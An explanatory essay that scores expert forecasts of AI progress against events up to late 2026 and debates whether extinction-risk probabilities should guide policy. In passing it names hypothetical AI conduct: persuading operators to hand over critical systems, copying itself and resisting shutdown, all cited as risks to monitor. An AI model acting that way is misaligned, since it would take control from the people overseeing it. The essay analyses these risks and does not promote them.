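Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven famous mathematical problems. The median forecast of the 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

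On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Todd dates AI's first solution of a problem at this level earlier, to September.

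The 60% forecast was for the event happening by 2040, so its happening in 2026 doesn't make the forecast wrong. The 10% forecast for 2027 is a fairer test, and its squared error is 0.81. But the experts differed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less by that year. One in ten gave about 45% or more by 2027.

Many of those with low forecasts argued from history. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone at all would solve another by the end of 2027 was about 9%, close to the median expert's forecast of 10%. Others doubted that language models could invent the new concepts such problems seemed to need. Those with high forecasts pointed to rapid progress on mathematical benchmarks and to Google DeepMind's statement that it was close to solving one of the problems.

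Some of the pessimism came from the prize rules rather than from doubts about AI's abilities. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many respondents with low forecasts thought this made the early dates nearly impossible. Their answers may therefore understate how likely they thought a proof was.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus were also too cautious. In November 2025, they gave AI a 38% chance of being the next to solve a Millennium problem (isinlor 2020, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*). On a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus 2024), 17 forecasters later gave a median date of December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, so the Riemann proof doesn't settle it. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead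 near the end.

### Other tasks that seemed decades away

ESPAI respondents were further off than LEAP's. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem like this one by 2050. If the chance were the same every year, that would imply about an 8% chance by November 2026. In the 2024 survey, the date was later, about 2054.

The Riemann proof may not strictly qualify, because Grace and colleagues asked when AI could solve such a problem "without more input from humans", and Alpöge provided guidance. A better match could be an internal OpenAI model's disproof of the 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported the May 2026 disproof in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Whichever result counts, a forecast of 2050 now looks more than 20 years too late.

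Researchers in the 2023 survey expected 33 of its 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. The six they expected to take longer are the most revealing to check.

| Task | 50% likely by, in the 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem alone | 2050 | Done with some human guidance, and arguably without it |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | Proving them is within reach; choosing them alone is less clear |
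| Carry out a machine learning study and write a conference paper alone | 2042 | Partly |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Too early to score |
| Replicate a published machine learning study | 2035 | Probably feasible |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2035 | Too early to score |

The entry for machine learning papers is a judgment call because the evidence is mixed. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but people supervised it. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they examined useful. AI is much further along in this work than a forecast of 2042 suggests, but it still falls short of doing a whole study alone.

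AI also completed several tasks with earlier forecast dates ahead of schedule. Researchers estimated a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, which current coding agents can already do. They did not expect AI to find and patch a flaw in widely used open-source software until the early 2030s. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had found and patched bugs in such software.

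AI has made no comparable progress in physical work, where the 2016 respondents were too optimistic. Elon Musk's prediction of AGI by 2025 was also wrong, at least by the definitions most surveys use. Forecasters have therefore underestimated AI in mathematics, coding and revenue, and sometimes overestimated it in robotics and games. Moving every forecast 20 years earlier because of the Riemann proof would ignore those overestimates.

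### Does faster progress mean more danger?

People who underestimated AI did not necessarily underestimate its risks. Unexpectedly good benchmark results are mainly evidence about whether powerful AI will arrive, not about whether it would then cause a catastrophe. Someone who gave powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 and now gives it 60% should triple their estimate of catastrophe from it by that date, if nothing else has changed. But the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment had already given powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100. Raising that to 100% would move their median estimate of existential catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Their estimate was low because they had doubts about what powerful AI would do, which a proof about prime numbers does little to resolve.

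Faster progress could also make powerful AI more dangerous, as LEAP's experts expect. Their median probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 is 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If a panelist accepts both figures and considers only those two scenarios, raising her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60% raises her overall estimate from 3.6% to 6.8%. By the panel's reasoning, forecasters who wrongly expected slow progress should now be more worried.

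The AI Digest survey comes closest to a direct test because it asked about dangerous capabilities as well as benchmarks. Respondents estimated whether OpenAI would raise the pre-safeguard risk level it assigns to its models in several areas.

| Area | Change in risk level | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
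| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Not scored, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The three scored forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The clearest error was about weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, and they seem to have been right. But they overlooked that a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met that condition. That judgment is disputable because Binksmith and colleagues expected in May 2025 that a change in OpenAI's framework would make the question impossible to score. Epoch AI also cites a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help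 people with biological tasks.

Most of these respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, yet they underestimated a specific danger one year ahead. The rating describes a model's ability to help a novice make a weapon before OpenAI adds safeguards, which is different from an attack. Better AI can also help defenders, as Claude did by patching the software it was verifying. Whether the danger has grown as fast as the capability depends on how well these safeguards and defenses work, which none of the forecasts scored so far covered.

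## Should decisions rest on numbers this uncertain?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they accept such forecasts as academic work and as a possible aid to private companies, but object to basing laws on them. They argue that a government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, owes a justification to the people it keeps from using them, and can't give one if the forecaster can't explain where the estimate came from.

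Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic: induction, deduction and personal judgment. Induction relies on past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the "reference class", and choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Extinction from AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these helps anyone estimate whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

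Deduction relies on a theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Nuclear test data and physics show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Comparisons with the brain's computing power, like Cotra's, rest on much less well-supported assumptions and address only when AGI might arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

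That leaves personal judgment. XPT participants wrote long explanations of their forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might persuade its operators to hand over critical systems, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. A quarter of the AI experts gave extinction at least a 12% chance, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it a chance at least 100 times smaller.

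### Catching a forecaster who exaggerates

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to respond to the idea that a good track record might make up for a missing explanation. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One forecaster reports them exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

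Under the Brier score, the second forecaster's expected penalty on an event with a true probability *p* below 1% is too high by (0.01 − *p*)². The excess averages about 0.000033, and only one event in 100 is affected, so the difference is about 0.00000033 per forecast. Luck changes the score on a single forecast by about 0.3, and the average over *N* forecasts by about 0.3 ÷ √*N*. It would therefore take roughly a trillion forecasts to tell which forecaster is better.

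The trillion figure applies only if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 questions would be enough, or about 800 if every event had a true probability below 1%. A simpler check is to have one forecaster estimate the chances of many unrelated events. If she gives 1% to each of 1,000 events, she should expect about ten to happen, and if none do, her estimates are almost certainly too high. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this error undetectable. But the 800 questions would be about things like floods, coups and bankruptcies, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to superintelligence.

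They also expect the estimates to be too high, partly because of who becomes an AI researcher or a forecaster, and partly because some forecasting sites use a logarithmic score. Under that score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to something that doesn't happen receives almost none, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. This incentive disappears for extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty.

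### Precision and attention

Hubinger's post revived the argument in September 2026. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that a percentage sounds like a measurement and that people accept this one because of the speaker's reputation. She adds that combining baseless numbers produces another baseless number. That is true if the guesses contain no information, but combining them helps when they contain some, as it did on the XPT's near-term questions.

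Numbers also lose their meaning as people repeat them. Shendruk gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, though he had written "within the next decade". Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, who, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. They describe a cycle in which experts turn vague fears into numbers, which officials then turn back into vague feelings.

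Shendruk and Harford both worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from other dangers. Shendruk points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents in which AI allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, including fraud with faked videos. Harford lists nuclear war, pandemics and financial collapse among the dangers people may be forgetting. Neither shows that talk of extinction has reduced work on other problems, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 were worried about both.

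Harford's other objection is that even a perfect forecast can fail to show people what to do. Planners at a mainframe manufacturer once forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, without asking what kind of machine would supply it. Even if their forecast had been exactly right, they could still have built mainframes when customers wanted laptops. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of extinction was 10% would not know from that number which safeguards to adopt.

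### Do the replies work?

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, replies that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that rushes a technology or regulates it is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if it never writes the guess down. She is right, but the decision often doesn't require a specific number. To reject a costly measure, an official only has to believe that the risk is below some level. Writing a guess down also doesn't make it more accurate.

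Molly Hickman, then a product manager at Metaculus, argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. Such tracking works for benchmarks and revenue but not yet for extinction, since forecasters' accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risks. Stated numbers are still easier to criticize than vague warnings. Because Carlsmith gave a probability for each of his six premises, his reviewers could identify the ones they rejected.

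Grace also argues that surveys refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. They are good evidence against that claim, even allowing for bias in who responds. Surveys are a good way to find out what researchers think, although Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ignore them. The results justify investigating the danger but can't measure how great it is, and Grace herself recommends "more dedicated analysis" over acting on the exact numbers.

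Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, Aryeh Englander objected that the risk could also be high, and asked why policies shouldn't have to help in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. In a footnote, they place the burden of proof on those who would limit people's freedom. That principle can justify leaving AI unrestricted when the evidence is poor, but it isn't evidence that restrictions are dangerous.

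### When the number changes the decision

In a comment on a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a doctoral researcher suggests first working out how high p(doom) would have to be for a particular sacrifice to be worthwhile. The researcher argues that people care about p(doom) mainly because they would accept larger sacrifices to reduce it if it were higher.

A measure that costs *C* is worth taking if

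p × r × L > C

where *p* is the probability of the loss without the measure, *r* is the share of that probability the measure removes, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, and that the measure removes 1% of the risk. The expected benefit is $1 billion if *p* is 0.1% and $100 billion if *p* is 10%.

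| Cost of the measure | Worth it at p = 0.1%? | Worth it at p = 10%? | Probability at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Yes | Yes | 0.02% |
| $5 billion | No | Yes | 0.5% |
| $50 billion | No | Yes | 5% |
| $300 billion | No | No | 30% |

The measure is worth taking at either probability if it costs less than $1 billion, and at neither if it costs more than $100 billion. People who disagree about the risk by a factor of 100 can therefore agree to fund a cheap testing laboratory and to reject a very expensive ban that would achieve little. The estimate matters when the cost falls between those two figures, because the measure is then worth taking at the higher probability but not at the lower one.

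The result depends just as much on *r*. If the measure removed only 0.1% of the risk, every cost limit in the example would fall by a factor of ten. If the measure increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, *r* would be negative, and a higher *p* would make the measure worse. Few researchers have tried to estimate *r*. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes one attempt, a RAND study in which 24 US experts considered which legal and policy measures would make AI catastrophes less likely.

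### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The formula gives strange results when *L* is human extinction. If a government values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion, around 700 times the world's yearly output. Removing 1% of a one-in-a-million risk would then be worth $800 million. Some people also count everyone who would never be born. If those unborn people outnumbered people alive today by a million to one, removing 1% of a one-in-a-trillion risk would be worth about the same amount.

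Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk, yet the first would justify a thousand times as much spending. The same reasoning could justify spending on any imagined threat with high enough stakes, such as an alien invasion. A measure meant to reduce a risk might also have a tiny chance of causing a disaster, for instance by delaying a technology that would have stopped a pandemic. Whether to adopt it would then depend on the difference between two probabilities that nobody can estimate.

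A government that ignored every risk below one in a million would ignore ten separate dangers of one in two million each, even though together they come to five in a million.

None of this is a reason to dismiss a 1% or 10% risk. People insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a 1% chance of billions of deaths would justify drastic policies, and it might. Multiplying a probability that large by the harm is a normal way to weigh a risk, and the dispute is over whether the evidence supports 1%.

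### Ranges instead of points

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. But he prefers to present the whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, because he thinks averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

For a single decision that can't wait, though, the average is what the formula needs. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1%, and otherwise believes it is 10%, should use

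0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

In the example above, this gives the measure an expected benefit of $10.9 billion, so she should reject it at $50 billion.

The range becomes useful if she can investigate before deciding. Suppose she could learn for certain from a study which risk is the true one. The study would have a 10% chance of showing the higher risk, in which case the measure would bring a net gain of $50 billion, so the study is worth up to $5 billion to her. No real study would be so decisive. Even the best question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment was expected to close only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement.

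### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as defense planners do. The US military plans for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A government would similarly develop responses to several possible AI futures, including one in which AGI arrives very soon, and prioritize investments that help in all of them, such as technical staff and the ability to test AI systems.

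It would also decide in advance which events should make it reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing software projects that last several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The second may happen soon, judging by Anthropic's 26% estimate for Claude, though that estimate counts supervised work.

These triggers should prompt a reassessment rather than an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. However, a government can reassess indefinitely without acting.

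Different policies also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what an AI system has been shown to do, even before its release. They would base help for displaced workers on observed changes in employment. But a retraining system takes years to build, so governments would have to start building it before the layoffs.

Scenario planning still requires probabilities, because someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible and how to divide the budget among them. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with the argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If taken far enough, the argument can justify almost any precaution, while the harms of overreacting, such as research that never gets done, are hard to see.

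### Forecasts for each policy

A minister can't tell from a forecast of 20% whether a proposed law would change the risk to 15% or 25%. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasts of the risk under different government policies. The Forecasting Research Institute has taken a step toward this by asking LEAP panelists about risk under slow and rapid AI progress, but a minister can't choose the pace of progress as she can a law.

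Such forecasts need a baseline, and a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that AI has one. Climate scientists can estimate how much the planet would warm if nobody tried to prevent it. But a world with AI and no safety work is hard to imagine, because customers want products that follow instructions and AI companies therefore try to make their systems controllable anyway. Comparing two specific policies, such as current law and a licensing system, would avoid this problem.

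The answers could still mislead. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and governments pass a strict law in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 20% of the safe ones. In a dangerous world the law cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6%, and in a safe world there is no risk. Then

P(catastrophe | law) = 0.8 × 6% = 4.8%

P(catastrophe | no law) = 0.2 × 10% = 2%

The law prevents 40% of catastrophes where it matters, but it looks harmful because governments tend to pass it when the danger is real. Researchers can avoid this error by asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law passes.

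### Limits on acceptable risk

Regulators in other industries often set a limit on risk and require companies to stay below it. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive holds that an industrial activity should impose a yearly risk of death of no more than one in 10,000 on a member of the public, and it regards one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, companies must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

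Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, or 100 times the upper limit. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about one in 20,000 a year, which is half the upper limit but 50 times the broadly acceptable level. By this standard, AI companies would have to stop if Hubinger is right, and would have to spend heavily on safety even if the superforecasters are right. The standard is lenient for AI, because regulators usually set stricter limits for accidents that could kill many people at once.

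An aircraft manufacturer can show that it meets the limit by testing parts and counting failures. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it difficult to decide how high the probability of a model undermining human control must be before safeguards become mandatory. Even with an agreed limit, regulators might not know when a model had crossed it, because the model's abilities could combine in unexpected ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes tracking abilities that a model would gain before a loss of control, such as copying itself or resisting shutdown. Regulators can test for these abilities, but someone still has to judge how much danger each one implies.

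### Forecasts that change the future

Published forecasts may affect how AI develops. Moore's Law began as an observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. Sarma and colleagues describe how the industry adopted it as a timetable, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon could similarly speed up its development by attracting money and talent.

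Warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if nobody issues a warning, and that each percentage point in a published forecast leads governments to remove 5% of that risk. The outcome is then

actual risk = 10% × (1 − 5 × published forecast)

Publishing a forecast of 10% prompts action that reduces the risk to 5%, so the forecast is too high. Publishing a forecast of 5% prompts less action and leaves the risk at 7.5%, so the forecast is too low. Only a forecast of about 6.7% matches the risk that remains after it is published. A forecaster who wanted to save lives might still prefer to announce 10%. If the next decade then passed without a catastrophe, critics could cite that as proof that she had exaggerated.

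Harford tells an older story about a forecast with a purpose. Louis XI of France planned to execute his astrologer, but first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, which saved his life.

### What official bodies have done

U.S. law requires the secretary of homeland security to report every ten years on global catastrophic and existential risk, with expert estimates of how likely it is over the next 30 years. The law's definition of existential risk, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, covers only human extinction, so permanent disempowerment would not count. RAND (2024) carried out the first assessment, which covered AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. One section explains why the assessment did not focus on probabilities.

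Britain's House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee described existential risk in words, not numbers, in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). According to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, the committee considered it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialize within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within a decade. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean about 80% to 90%. On that scale, the committee's wording implies a 10% to 20% chance of an existential disaster within ten years, at least as high as Hubinger's lower bound. The committee can hardly have meant that, because it thought fears of existential risk were exaggerated, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

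The wording also failed to reassure everyone in Parliament. In the Lords debate on the report in November 2024, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, one member said that three years was little comfort to people who hoped to live longer than that. Narayanan and Kapoor blame such confusion on numbers, but it arose here even though the report avoided them.

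The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, gives no probability for loss of control. According to the report, some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites this disagreement as a reason to develop better methods of assessment. The 2026 edition of the safety report also gives no probability, although its chair, Yoshua Bengio, publicly gave his own estimate in 2023.

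Bengio and colleagues do publish probabilities for the pace of AI progress. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. That figure must refer to the superforecasters, since the experts had started higher. For the state of AI in 2030, the report presents four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. It calls all four plausible and gives none a probability.

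This division is close to the one Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because people can check the forecasts of progress within a few years. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, together with security experts to discuss warning signs of more autonomous AI and "no-regrets" government actions, which don't depend on a precise estimate. In the example above, these are the actions that cost less than $1 billion.
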